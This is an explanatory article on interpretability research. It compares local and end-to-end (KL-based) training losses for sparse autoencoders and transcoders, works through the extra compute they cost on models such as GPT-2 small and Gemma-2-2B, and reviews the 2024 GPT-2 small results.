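# Are downstream-aware losses for sparse dictionaries worth their extra compute?

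## Local and downstream losses, and the measures used to compare them

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through twelve layers. Between layers, each token has an activation vector, a list of 768 numbers that holds what the model has computed about the token so far. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

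The single numbers in an activation vector seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, each concept as a direction in the space of activations, so any one number mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling those directions apart. It is a small network that researchers train on top of a frozen model, and in its basic form it has two steps:

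h = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D h + c

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list h, and ReLU sets every negative entry of h to zero. The decoder builds an approximation x̂ by multiplying each column of D, a learned direction, by its entry in h and adding the results. A feature is one entry of h together with its direction, and the dictionary is the whole set of features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries for GPT-2 small that start with 46,080 features, sixty for each number in the activation vector.

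With that many features and no further restriction, an SAE could copy its input by activating thousands of them at once, without making the input easier to interpret. Sparsity is the requirement that only a few features are active on any token. Some researchers penalize the sum of the entries of h in the training loss. Others use a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, or BatchTopK, which applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens.

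A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's features describe a state. The transcoders in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) are a typical size. Each covers one MLP in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and has 131,072 features, of which 128 are active on a token. The features of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders produces a sparse stand-in for the original model, called a replacement model, which researchers can use to try to trace how an answer was produced.

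### The local loss

The standard way to train an SAE compares its output with the true activations at the same place:

local loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error, whose average over the data is the mean squared error (MSE) up to a constant. The second is the sparsity penalty, which λ scales and TopK dictionaries omit. For a transcoder, the true output of the MLP replaces x in the error term. The local loss takes little compute because calculating it doesn't involve any later part of the model.

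Braun and colleagues argue that a feature's contribution to MSE may be a poor guide to its contribution to the model's behaviour, so an SAE can use much of its limited capacity on patterns in the data that the model hardly uses. They call a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution, and they propose training SAEs directly to learn such features.

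### Four set-ups under one name

A downstream loss puts x̂ in place of x, runs the rest of the model on it, and compares what comes out. If p is the original distribution over next tokens and q the distribution with the dictionary inserted, the usual comparison is the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training backpropagates the error through the model's later layers but updates only the dictionary.

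Authors call this "end-to-end" training, but they have used the name for at least four objectives. The plainest is KL and nothing else apart from sparsity:

KL + λ‖h‖₁

Braun and colleagues trained one family of SAEs this way. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) used the same objective with a TopK rule, which leaves KL as the entire loss. The trouble is that many different activations can lead to the same output. An SAE trained on KL alone might get the next-token probabilities right with a direction that exploits a later-layer transformation the original model uses for other purposes, or not at all.

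To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained another family with KL plus MSE at the later layers. For a dictionary at layer l of a model with L layers, the loss is

KL + λ‖h‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖², with k running from l + 1 to L − 1

where xₖ is the original activation at layer k and x̂ₖ the activation there once the dictionary is in place. The sum begins one layer after the dictionary. That is deliberate: with no error term at its own layer, the SAE is free to drop whatever the later layers ignore. The authors concede that the added terms may also bring back some features of little functional importance. They set the weight β by hand, at 2.5 for two of the layers they studied and 0.05 for a third.

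A third version combines KL with MSE at the dictionary's own layer. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, uses

½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α KL )

and resets α on every batch to the ratio of the MSE to the KL, so that both terms carry equal weight. (The ratio varied between 50 and 1,000 across models, layers and ways of scaling the activations, which is why a fixed α would need tuning each time.) This loss pulls the SAE back towards the very activations that the 2024 loss allowed it to neglect.

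The difference is easy to miss because Karvonen describes the 2024 method as "KL+MSE". That label fits one of the two 2024 losses, but only if the MSE is taken at later layers. Neither loss had an MSE term at the dictionary's own layer, and Braun and colleagues list such a term among the variations they had not explored. Karvonen's end-to-end baseline balances KL against MSE to match the size of the ordinary local loss, so it too seems to use the same-layer term. If so, its results are evidence about a third method and bear only indirectly on the two 2024 losses.

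Finally, KL can be computed with every MLP replaced at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders for all four MLPs of a small language model against the KL at its output. In the clean-input version, each transcoder receives the activations that the original model computed; in the error-propagating version, it receives activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. Transcoders trained together can also learn to cancel one another's errors, which a single SAE in an otherwise intact model cannot do.

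### Why the losses disagree

Let d = x̂ − x be the error the dictionary makes on some token. At d = 0 the KL is zero, which is the lowest value it can take, so its slope there is zero as well and the leading term for small errors is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀHd

The quantity vᵀHv measures how sensitive the output distribution is to an error along the unit vector v. Here H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J contains the derivatives of the model's raw output scores with respect to the activations. To this order, H is the same whichever of the two distributions comes first in the KL. The squared error, dᵀd, replaces H with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the output is equally sensitive in every direction.

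Suppose activations vary along two independent directions, A and B, and the dictionary can represent only one. It reproduces the component along that direction exactly and replaces the other component with its mean. Direction A has variance 9 and sensitivity 0.001, and direction B has variance 1 and sensitivity 0.1. Assume also that errors along the two directions do not interact in H.

| Direction kept | Squared error left | KL left |
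|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 |
| B | 9 | ½ × 0.001 × 9 = 0.0045 |

Training on MSE keeps A, because losing B adds only 1 to the loss, while training on KL keeps B and ends with about an eleventh of the output error. In general, the local loss ranks directions by their variance, and the downstream loss ranks them by variance times sensitivity. The two rankings agree when the directions with the most variance also have the most effect on the output, and the extra compute then brings no benefit.

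*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves, also in two dimensions, that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity even though each preserves some quantity better than the other does.

Directions like A exist in real models. Braun and colleagues took the direction along which GPT-2 small's activations vary most just before layer 10. At every position except the first, they replaced the activation's component along that direction with one from a different text. The KL was 0.01, smaller than the same replacement produced for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variation.

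This argument is limited because the quadratic formula holds for small errors, and SAE errors are often large. H also differs from token to token, so training responds to its average over the training text, and a direction that matters a great deal only in rare situations can get little weight. In directions where H is close to zero, KL barely constrains the SAE. For example, later layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so an SAE can return a much shorter vector than it received without raising KL much. (KL still rises somewhat, since later layers add their own contributions at the usual size.) The added MSE terms are meant to restrict this freedom, which is a good reason to expect KL-only training to be erratic in ways that do not show up in the output.

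### What the comparisons measure

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Lower is better if everything else is equal, but nearly every other measure changes with L0, so a fair comparison requires holding it fixed or plotting the other measures against it. L0 is harder to interpret for transcoders because a single cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues count active elements in three different ways. Some papers also report the number of alive features, which are those active at least once over a long stretch of text.

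Cross-entropy increase measures fidelity. A model's cross-entropy loss is the average negative log probability it gave to the actual next token, and the increase is how much this loss rises when x̂ replaces x. Some papers instead report "loss recovered", which rescales the result so that 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. This scale can make damage look small. If the original loss is 3.0 and zeroing the activations raises it to 10.0, a dictionary that raises it to 3.14 scores 0.98. KL itself and the MSE at later layers also serve as measures. Later-layer MSE indicates whether the computation after the dictionary still resembles the original.

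Researchers mostly measure interpretability using other language models. Braun and colleagues had one model write an explanation of a feature from the five examples that activate it most, then scored the feature by how well a second model could predict its activations on further text from that explanation alone. Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, in which a model has to pick out the only text in a set that does not activate the feature. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Both methods give high scores to features with a coherent theme, but they don't test whether that theme is related to what the feature does inside the model.

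Seed consistency measures whether a second training run from another random start finds the same features. The usual calculation matches each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones), then averages these best-match scores. Even random vectors score above zero because they have near neighbours too. In the comparison by Bushnaq and colleagues, the untrained starting vectors of their method scored about 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give the measure, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case two runs could differ and both be right.

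The broadest set of tests comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, whose first author also wrote the finetuning paper above. It has eight measures. Two are loss recovered and an automated interpretability score, and the other six are tasks:

| Task | Procedure | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a simple classifier for a known concept on one or a few features | The classifier is accurate, so the concept has its own feature |
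| Feature absorption | Look for gaps in a general feature, such as "starts with S", that more specific features fill | Few gaps |
| RAVEL | Change features to alter one attribute, such as the country Paris is in | The country changes and the language spoken there does not |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Start from a classifier that confuses profession with gender, and switch off the gender features | The classifier gets better at profession |
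| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the features for one class among several | Only the classifier for that class gets worse |
| Unlearning | Push features linked to hazardous biology to negative values | Answers on that subject get worse and other knowledge survives |

### When the training target is also the test

Cross-entropy increase is the most common headline number in these comparisons, and it is close to what a KL-trained dictionary minimises. If r is the true distribution of the next token, the expected increase is Σ r(t) log( p(t) / q(t) ), which is the KL formula with r in place of the first p. Language models are trained to bring p close to r, so the two quantities should usually be close too. It is therefore unsurprising that a KL-trained dictionary does better on this measure than a locally trained one. The size of its advantage is still informative, and so are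 results on measures that neither loss contains.

Braun and colleagues anticipated the objection and put it in terms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability research ought to prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise directly for proxies of that. This seems to answer the charge of unfairness, since anyone who wants a low cross-entropy increase for its own sake has no reason to train on something else. But their reply does not show that the dictionary reaches the right output through the features the model uses, and they added later-layer terms to their loss because they had that doubt. Karvonen and colleagues call good fidelity at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient. In their extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per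 token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly while providing no insight.

One remedy is to test transcoders under conditions other than those they were trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate every set of transcoders with clean inputs, with propagated errors, and with only one MLP replaced at a time, regardless of how the set was trained. A transcoder that had truly copied its MLP would do about equally well in all three conditions.

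The SAEBench tasks are not neutral either. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP need only the dictionary and stored activations from its own layer, so an SAE can score well on them by keeping information present at that layer, whether or not the model later uses it. Direction A in the example is information of this kind, and the local loss keeps it. Karvonen raises the possibility that end-to-end SAEs might score lower on such tasks while representing the model's internal computation more faithfully.

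## What the extra model passes cost

With the local loss, each training step runs text through the frozen model only up to the dictionary's layer, then updates the dictionary.

End-to-end training adds three pieces of work. The clean pass, which runs the model without the dictionary, has to continue to the output to produce the original next-token distribution. A second forward pass runs from the dictionary's layer to the output with the dictionary inserted, and a backward pass returns through the same layers. Updating the dictionary takes the same compute as before. MSE terms at later layers add very little compute, since the two forward passes already produce those activations.

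### The estimate of 48 times

Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training of six SAEs at a model's middle layer can take up to 48 times as much compute for activation collection, meaning the work done in the language model and not in the dictionaries. The figure is a product of three factors, 4 × 2 × 6:

- The 4 stands for two forward passes and one backward pass, with the backward pass counted as two forward passes.
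- The 2 is for early stopping. Local training can halt at the middle layer and skip half the model.
- The 6 is for sharing, since one set of activations can train all six local SAEs.

The estimate of 4 forward passes looks too high. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes because it calculates how the loss changes with both the input and the weights of each layer. When the weights are frozen, only the input calculation is necessary. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which uses a backward pass through a frozen model to choose layers for an SAE, puts the compute for such a pass at about one forward pass. That lowers the estimate from 4 to 3.

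The second pass and the backward pass also skip every layer before the dictionary. At the middle layer, each takes half the compute of a full pass, so the total is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 full passes. Local training with early stopping uses half a pass, so the ratio is 4, whereas Karvonen's first two factors give 8.

More generally, let f be the fraction of the model's computation that comes before the dictionary. Then

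local: f

end-to-end: 1 + 2(1 − f) = 3 − 2f

in units of one full forward pass. The ratio is 16 when f is one sixth, 4 when it is one half, and 1.6 when it is five sixths. Early layers pay more on both counts: the local run has less of the model to get through, and the end-to-end run has more of it to go through again in each direction.

### A worked example on Gemma-2-2B

These ratios leave out the compute needed to update the dictionary, which both methods require. Karvonen notes that the actual time saved depends on how large the SAE is relative to the model.

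As an example, we can use a dictionary of 65,536 features placed halfway through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. According to *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), the model has 26 layers, a width of 2,304 and 2.02 billion parameters outside its embedding table. The table holds another 0.59 billion. Looking up a token's vector in the table takes almost no compute, but the model also uses the table at the end to score all 256,128 possible next tokens, which requires a full matrix multiplication.

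A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. The dictionary has 2 × 65,536 × 2,304 = 302 million weights and takes about six FLOP for each, counting forward and backward. (Six is slightly too many, because nothing before the encoder needs a gradient.) In billions of FLOP (GFLOP) per token, with totals added before rounding:

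| Computation | Local | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 layers, clean pass | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Last 13 layers and output scores, clean pass | none | 3.20 |
| The same with the dictionary inserted | none | 3.20 |
| Backward pass through the same part | none | 3.20 |
| Dictionary, forward and backward | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Total | 3.84 | 13.45 |

End-to-end training takes about 3.5 times as much compute as local training. More than a quarter of that compute goes to output scores, work that end-to-end training does three times and local training never needs. The count leaves out comparing each token with earlier ones in the attention blocks, which adds a few percent at a context of 1,024 tokens.

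The ratio depends on the size of the dictionary. It rises to 4.9 with 16,384 features and falls to 1.3 with about a million, because updating a dictionary that large takes far more compute than all of the language model's passes. Counting only the language model's compute, the ratio is 5.7.

Karvonen's timings provide a rough check on this count. Runs that used the local loss for 95% of the tokens and KL plus same-layer MSE for the rest took about half as long as runs that used the combined loss throughout. The forward pass didn't stop early in the local phase, so that phase used 7.04 GFLOP per token on this count. For a middle-layer dictionary, the count predicts a saving of 45%. Counting four full passes for the combined loss would predict 66%, which is further from what Karvonen observed.

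### Sharing the clean pass

Researchers usually train several dictionaries with different sizes or sparsity levels, which gives local training a further advantage. If six dictionaries of the same size share one run through the first 13 layers, each accounts for only a sixth of that run's compute.

The factor of 6 in Karvonen's estimate is based on the assumption that end-to-end runs can't share anything, which seems too strict. The clean pass depends only on the text and the frozen model, so six dictionaries trained side by side on the same text could share it. Each would still need its own second pass and backward pass, because each inserts a different output.

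| Set-up | Local, GFLOP per token | End-to-end, GFLOP per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 3.84 | 13.45 | 3.5 |
| Six, only the local ones share | 2.15 | 13.45 | 6.3 |
| Six, both kinds share | 2.15 | 9.09 | 4.2 |
| Local activations already on disk | 1.81 | 13.45 | 7.4 |

Karvonen's figure of 48 corresponds to the second row without the dictionary's compute. By the count used here, that figure is about 34, or 22 if the end-to-end runs share too. Including the dictionary updates reduces the difference in the compute a researcher would actually use to between four and six times.

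### Measured runtimes on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues report how long their GPT-2 small runs took on a single A100 GPU, with 46,080 features and 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They number layers from zero and place the SAE just before the named layer, so two layers precede the SAE at layer 2 and ten precede the one at layer 10. All three losses include a sparsity penalty.

| Layer | Local | KL | KL and later-layer MSE | KL ÷ local | KL, predicted |
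|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3h 45m | 12h 24m | 12h 30m | 3.3 | 12h 50m |
| 6 | 4h 45m | 11h 20m | 11h 24m | 2.4 | 11h 16m |
| 10 | 5h 19m | 10h 12m | 10h 20m | 1.9 | 9h 42m |

As expected, placing the dictionary at a later layer makes local runs slower and end-to-end runs faster, and the later-layer MSE terms add between four and eight minutes.

The last column is a stricter test because the only timings it uses come from the local runs. Moving the SAE from layer 2 to layer 10 puts eight more layers in front of it and adds 94 minutes, so running one layer forward takes about 12 minutes over the whole training run. Subtracting two layers' time from the layer 2 run leaves about 3h 22m for the dictionary. Scoring GPT-2's 50,257 possible next tokens takes as many operations as 5.5 layers, or about 64 minutes. Each prediction is the total time for the clean pass, the second pass, a backward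 pass counted as one forward pass, and the dictionary. All the predictions are within about 5% of the measured times.

If the backward pass took as long as two forward passes, the same calculation would give 15h 51m at layer 2 and 11h 09m at layer 10, both longer than the actual runtimes. Four full passes would take about 17 hours at any layer. So the runtimes fit the lower count better, at least for one small model on one kind of GPU.

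When the dictionary is large, the extra model passes increase total compute by a smaller factor. At layer 2, five sixths of the model comes after the SAE, and the formula for model passes alone gives a ratio of 16, even without counting the output scores. The measured ratio is 3.3 because the dictionary has 71 million weights, nearly as many as the model's twelve layers combined (85 million), and takes up most of the local run.

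Other timings come out higher than the count. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, reimplemented both kinds of SAE and timed them on one A100:

| Model | Local, hours | End-to-end, hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 24.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.2 | 50.0 | 6.1 |

Their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries have 36,864 features, for which the method above predicts a ratio of 4.2 at the middle layer. The timings don't separate model passes from dictionary updates, so it's hard to say where the rest comes from. The long backward pass may have used the GPU less efficiently than the count assumes. In any case, 3.5 should not be read as an upper limit for models of this size. All of these figures compare runs on equal amounts of text and don't measure the hours each method needs to reach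 a given loss.

### Storage and memory

With local training, the language model doesn't have to run while the dictionary trains, because its activations can be computed and saved beforehand. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), for example, trains its SAEs on saved activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the largest case in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations for eight billion tokens at a single place in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes.

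They calculate that even at that size, storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs at will and vary the sparsity separately from other settings. But training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model requires reading more than one gibibyte per second to avoid waiting for data, so they built servers that read each activation once and passed it to several training jobs. They would favour generating activations on the fly if disk space were limited, fast reads weren't available, or they knew the exact settings in advance.

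End-to-end training could also store part of its clean pass, though less conveniently. The full next-token distribution for Gemma-2-2B is 256,128 numbers per token, 111 times the size of the activation vector. Saving the model's final vector and recomputing the scores from it would take less storage. In the worked example, this would cut the 13.45 GFLOP by about 4 GFLOP, but the second pass and the backward pass would still have to run.

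Those two passes also determine how much memory training needs. With activations on disk, local training doesn't need the language model on the GPU. End-to-end training has to keep the later layers there, along with intermediate results for the backward pass. For one sequence of 1,024 tokens, a single 32-bit copy of Gemma-2-2B's output scores takes about a gigabyte, and the loss compares two sets of scores. Memory wasn't the bottleneck on GPT-2 small, where Braun and colleagues found that batches using 40 gigabytes or less already kept their 80-gigabyte GPU fully busy.

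### The loss of shuffling

Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so a batch of consecutive tokens is less varied than its size suggests. Local training avoids this by mixing activations from many texts. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle activations in groups of about a million, then train on batches of 4,096. End-to-end training can't do the same because the attention blocks after the dictionary need the earlier tokens of the same text. A batch of 4,096 tokens in sequences of 1,024 covers only four stretches of text.

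It's unclear how much this matters. Karvonen cites *Gemma Scope* for the claim that shuffling improves performance, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't test that claim. They write that a perfect shuffle would probably not improve much on their partial one, but that they hadn't checked this systematically.

Karvonen tested larger batches as a possible remedy. With KL plus same-layer MSE, SAEs that trained for 25 million tokens on batches of 2 sequences scored about the same on SAEBench as SAEs that trained on batches of 32. But these SAEs had already gone through their main training on shuffled activations, so the test doesn't cover dictionaries that learn from unshuffled text from the start. Karvonen's from-scratch comparisons don't measure the effect of unshuffled text either, because the local runs used the same unshuffled order as the end-to-end runs, so neither had any advantage from shuffling.

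## GPT-2 small, 2024: fewer active features for the same output error

The claim that downstream losses produce better dictionaries goes back to a paper that Braun and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, posted in May 2024. They called their SAEs a Pareto improvement on standard ones, meaning better on some measures and worse on none. In the documentation for their code library, *e2e_sae*, they describe the paper as an argument for training SAEs end to end rather than locally. Nearly all their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and was already five years old. The NeurIPS 2024 version has the same headline numbers and adds a grammar test.

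Earlier in 2024, Marks and colleagues had traced how SAE features affect a model's output and found that much of the effect came from the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Braun and colleagues thought the local loss might be responsible. A related kind of dictionary from 2023 had also been trained end to end, but its developers had needed to retrain the language model along with it to get adequate performance.

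### The runs

The study covers the residual stream (the activation vectors that pass from layer to layer) before layers 2, 6 and 10. The training runs are the ones timed above, with 46,080 features and 400,000 sequences in 25,000 batches of 16. The sequences contain about 410 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

All three losses (local, KL, and KL plus later-layer MSE) included an L1 sparsity penalty, but the same sparsity coefficient has a different effect under each because the error terms differ in scale. The three SAEs compared most closely at layer 6 had coefficients of 4, 3 and 50. Braun and colleagues therefore trained each kind of SAE at a range of coefficients and compared the curves of cross-entropy increase against L0. They measured cross-entropy increase and L0 on 500 sequences, and counted a feature as alive if it activated at least once in 500,000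 training tokens.

### The comparison at layer 6

For closer study, Braun and colleagues picked one SAE of each kind with roughly the same cross-entropy increase:

| Loss, each with an L1 penalty | Active features per token (L0) | Live features | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later-layer MSE | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

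GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on this text, so an increase of 0.145 raises its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 16%. The SAE trained on KL causes the same increase as the local one but uses 40% as many active features, so someone explaining the model's state on a typical token would have 28 features to look at instead of 69.

The third SAE has slightly more than half the local SAE's active features, but it also increases cross-entropy less, so the two are not matched on output error. Another local SAE at the same layer had an L0 of 42.8 and a cross-entropy increase of 0.228. Extending the line through the two local results suggests that a local SAE would need about 76 active features to match the third SAE's increase of 0.125, and probably more, because these curves flatten as L0 rises. An L0 of 76 is just over twice the third SAE's 36.8, which is consistent with the "fewer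 than half" in the slides Braun and colleagues prepared that October.

When L0 is held fixed instead, both kinds of end-to-end SAE at layer 6 increased cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. Braun and colleagues got this figure by interpolating between their runs for L0 from 50 to 300. They set the upper limit well below the activation vector's 768 dimensions and the lower limit roughly where cross-entropy starts to climb steeply.

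### Smaller gains near the end of the model

The gap varies by layer. Braun and colleagues also list SAEs with roughly equal L0 at each of the three layers:

| Layer | Local | KL | KL and later-layer MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (L0 18.4) | 0.043 (L0 18.6) | 0.039 (L0 17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (L0 42.8) | 0.099 (L0 39.7) | 0.124 (L0 36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (L0 74.9) | 0.131 (L0 62.3) | 0.144 (L0 70.2) |

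At layer 2, the end-to-end SAEs have about 40% of the local SAE's cross-entropy increase. At layer 10 they have 65% and 71%, so the 45% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole model. The layer 10 percentages would be a little lower if L0 matched exactly. The improvement is largest at layer 2, where end-to-end training also adds the most runtime.

At roughly equal cross-entropy, the local SAE at layer 2 had 73.5 active features, against 33.4 for the KL SAE and 36.2 for the one with later-layer terms. The gap was largest at layer 10 (162.7, against 62.3 and 70.2), but it overstates the saving because both end-to-end SAEs raised cross-entropy more than the local one did, by 0.131 and 0.144 against 0.122. Interpolating between the two local SAEs at layer 10 suggests that a local SAE would need at most about 153 features to match the KL SAE's cross-entropy and about 139 to match the other's.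 The savings are then factors of roughly 2.5 and 2, much as at layer 6.

Braun and colleagues saw the same kind of improvement on TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. In most of those runs, they compared only the local loss with KL.

They didn't test the gap between the curves for statistical significance, because repeating every run with several random seeds would have taken too much compute. But they repeated some runs at each layer with a second seed, which changed the starting weights and the training and evaluation text, and got similar results. The differences at layers 2 and 6 are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

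### The number of live features

A smaller live dictionary is useful because there are fewer features to label and search, but the evidence for this saving is weaker. It appears in the layer 6 comparison when the SAEs do equal damage. At roughly equal L0, the SAE trained on KL had more live features than the local one at layers 2 and 6 (25,000 against 21,000 at layer 6), although it also did much less damage.

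A higher learning rate also left fewer features alive at the same cross-entropy increase for all three losses, and up to a point it did little harm otherwise. Braun and colleagues looked into this because they had noticed that SAEs with larger gradients during training tended to end up with fewer live features. At layer 6, the average gradient of the SAE with later-layer terms was 27 times that of the local SAE. Some of the drop from 26,000 to 15,000 live features may therefore come from how training proceeded, rather than from which features the output depends on.

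Larger gradients probably don't fully explain why the end-to-end SAEs keep fewer features alive. At layer 10, the SAE with later-layer terms had smaller gradients than the local one and still kept fewer features alive (25,000 compared with 33,000), though it increased cross-entropy somewhat more. Raising the learning rate also reduced live features more for the end-to-end SAEs than for the local ones, so tuning it for each loss might widen the gap. Braun and colleagues kept the lower rate because L0 could rise slowly during training at higher ones.

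### A test on subject-verb agreement

Cross-entropy is an average over all kinds of text, so it reveals little about any particular ability. For the conference version, Braun and colleagues added a test of whether GPT-2 small still picks the right verb form with the SAE in place. It uses four sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, from simple ones ("The parents are") to ones with a clause between the subject and the verb ("The athlete that the managers like does"). A faithfulness score of 100% means that the model prefers the correct verb as strongly as it did without the SAE, and 0% means that it does no better than with the whole residual stream removed. Scores above 100% mean that the preference is stronger than it was without the SAE.

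Braun and colleagues found no clear pattern in the scores and concluded that end-to-end training offered no obvious benefit on these tasks. With L0 roughly equal, the local SAE at layer 10 scored 69% on sentences like the one about the athlete, while the SAE trained on KL scored 89%. At layer 6, the SAE with later-layer terms scored lowest on sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, at 79% compared with 93% for the local SAE.

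Averaging the scores' distance from 100% over the three layers and four templates gives a slightly more favourable picture of KL alone:

| SAEs matched on | Local | KL | KL and later-layer MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy increase | 7 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| L0 | 9 points | 4 points | 7 points |

Each average comes from twelve scores from three SAEs, and a few poor results at layer 10 account for much of the local SAEs' deficit. The later-layer terms seem to remove most of the advantage. The same happened when Braun and colleagues kept only the features with the largest effect on the task and replaced the rest with their averages. The SAE trained on KL needed comparatively few features to reach a high score, while the other two had roughly similar curves. A large gain in cross-entropy didn't reliably lead to a gain on this one ability.

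### More data and larger dictionaries

End-to-end runs take longer, so a fair comparison should give the local SAE the extra time too. Braun and colleagues tried two ways of using it, both at layer 6.

The first was more text. They trained each type of SAE on between 50,000 and 800,000 sequences. For the local SAE, 50,000 was clearly too few, but the results were almost the same at 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000. The SAE trained on KL kept improving up to 800,000, by smaller and smaller amounts, and the one with later-layer terms stopped improving at 400,000. A local run on 800,000 sequences should take about nine and a half hours, against a little over eleven for the standard KL run, so the compute is close to equal. Training the local SAE for another two hours would be unlikely to change much, since it had already levelled off at 200,000 sequences.

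The second was a larger dictionary. Increasing its size from 60 to 100 times the model's width (from 46,080 to 76,800 features) brought no noticeable improvement either. Results for all three losses stopped improving at around 60 times the width, while the number of live features kept rising.

These controls rule out the simplest objection, that the local SAEs were undertrained or too small. But they cover only one layer and one sparsity coefficient per loss, and Braun and colleagues changed the amount of data and the dictionary size separately. A larger dictionary may need more text before it shows any benefit, so a local SAE with both might have done better. This is a modest doubt because neither change made much difference alone, and I would not expect combining them to close a gap of more than two to one.

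### An L1 baseline

The tuning favored the baseline, the local SAE. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and training settings that gave it the best curve, mostly on TinyStories-1M to save time, and then used the same settings for the end-to-end SAEs. They did little to refine the loss with later-layer terms and think that other versions of it would probably work better. The study may therefore understate what a downstream loss can do within this family of SAEs.

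The family itself is the larger limitation. All the SAEs combine ReLU with an L1 penalty, which charges for the size of each activation as well as for its presence. Suppose that a single feature of unit length should have the value a. Minimising (a − h)² + λh gives

h = a − λ/2

as long as a is larger than λ/2, and zero otherwise. The penalty switches off weak features, which is its purpose, but it also makes every remaining feature too small by the same amount. Weak features lose the largest share of their value, so the output changes direction as well as length. A researcher who raises λ to get a lower L0 makes this shrinkage worse.

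Shrinkage probably harms a local SAE more than an end-to-end one. The local loss penalises a short output directly, whereas KL hardly does, because later layers rescale their input. At layer 6, the local SAE's output was on average 92% as long as its input, while the output of the SAE trained on KL was only 31% as long. Some of the gap at equal L0 may therefore come from how each loss interacts with the L1 penalty rather than from a better choice of features. It is hard to tell how much from these runs, because they all used L1.

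Better baselines appeared at about the same time. Braun et al. cite Gated SAEs, a 2024 design that reduces shrinkage and lowers the cross-entropy increase at a given L0 while still training locally. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, neither of which needs an L1 penalty, became common after the paper first appeared. JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero and leave those above it unchanged. Locally trained SAEs of these newer kinds already have a better tradeoff between L0 and cross-entropy increase, so the 2024 ratios can't be assumed to apply to them. Chen et al. and Karvonen made the comparison with newer SAEs in 2025, on larger models.

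## GPT-2 small, 2024: how output-trained features differ from locally trained ones

A researcher who places an SAE at layer 6 usually wants to know what the model has computed by that layer, but an SAE trained on KL can match the model's output and still describe layer 6 badly. Braun and colleagues checked for this in the three layer 6 SAEs they had matched on cross-entropy increase, and in similar sets at layers 2 and 10.

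### Errors at later layers

When inserted into the model at layer 6, the SAE trained on KL alone caused much larger errors in the activations at every later layer than the local SAE did, although the two raise cross-entropy almost equally. Adding MSE terms at later layers to the loss reduced the errors there to nearly the same level as the local SAE's. A clear gap remained only at layer 6 itself, where the loss has no term. SAEs at layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern.

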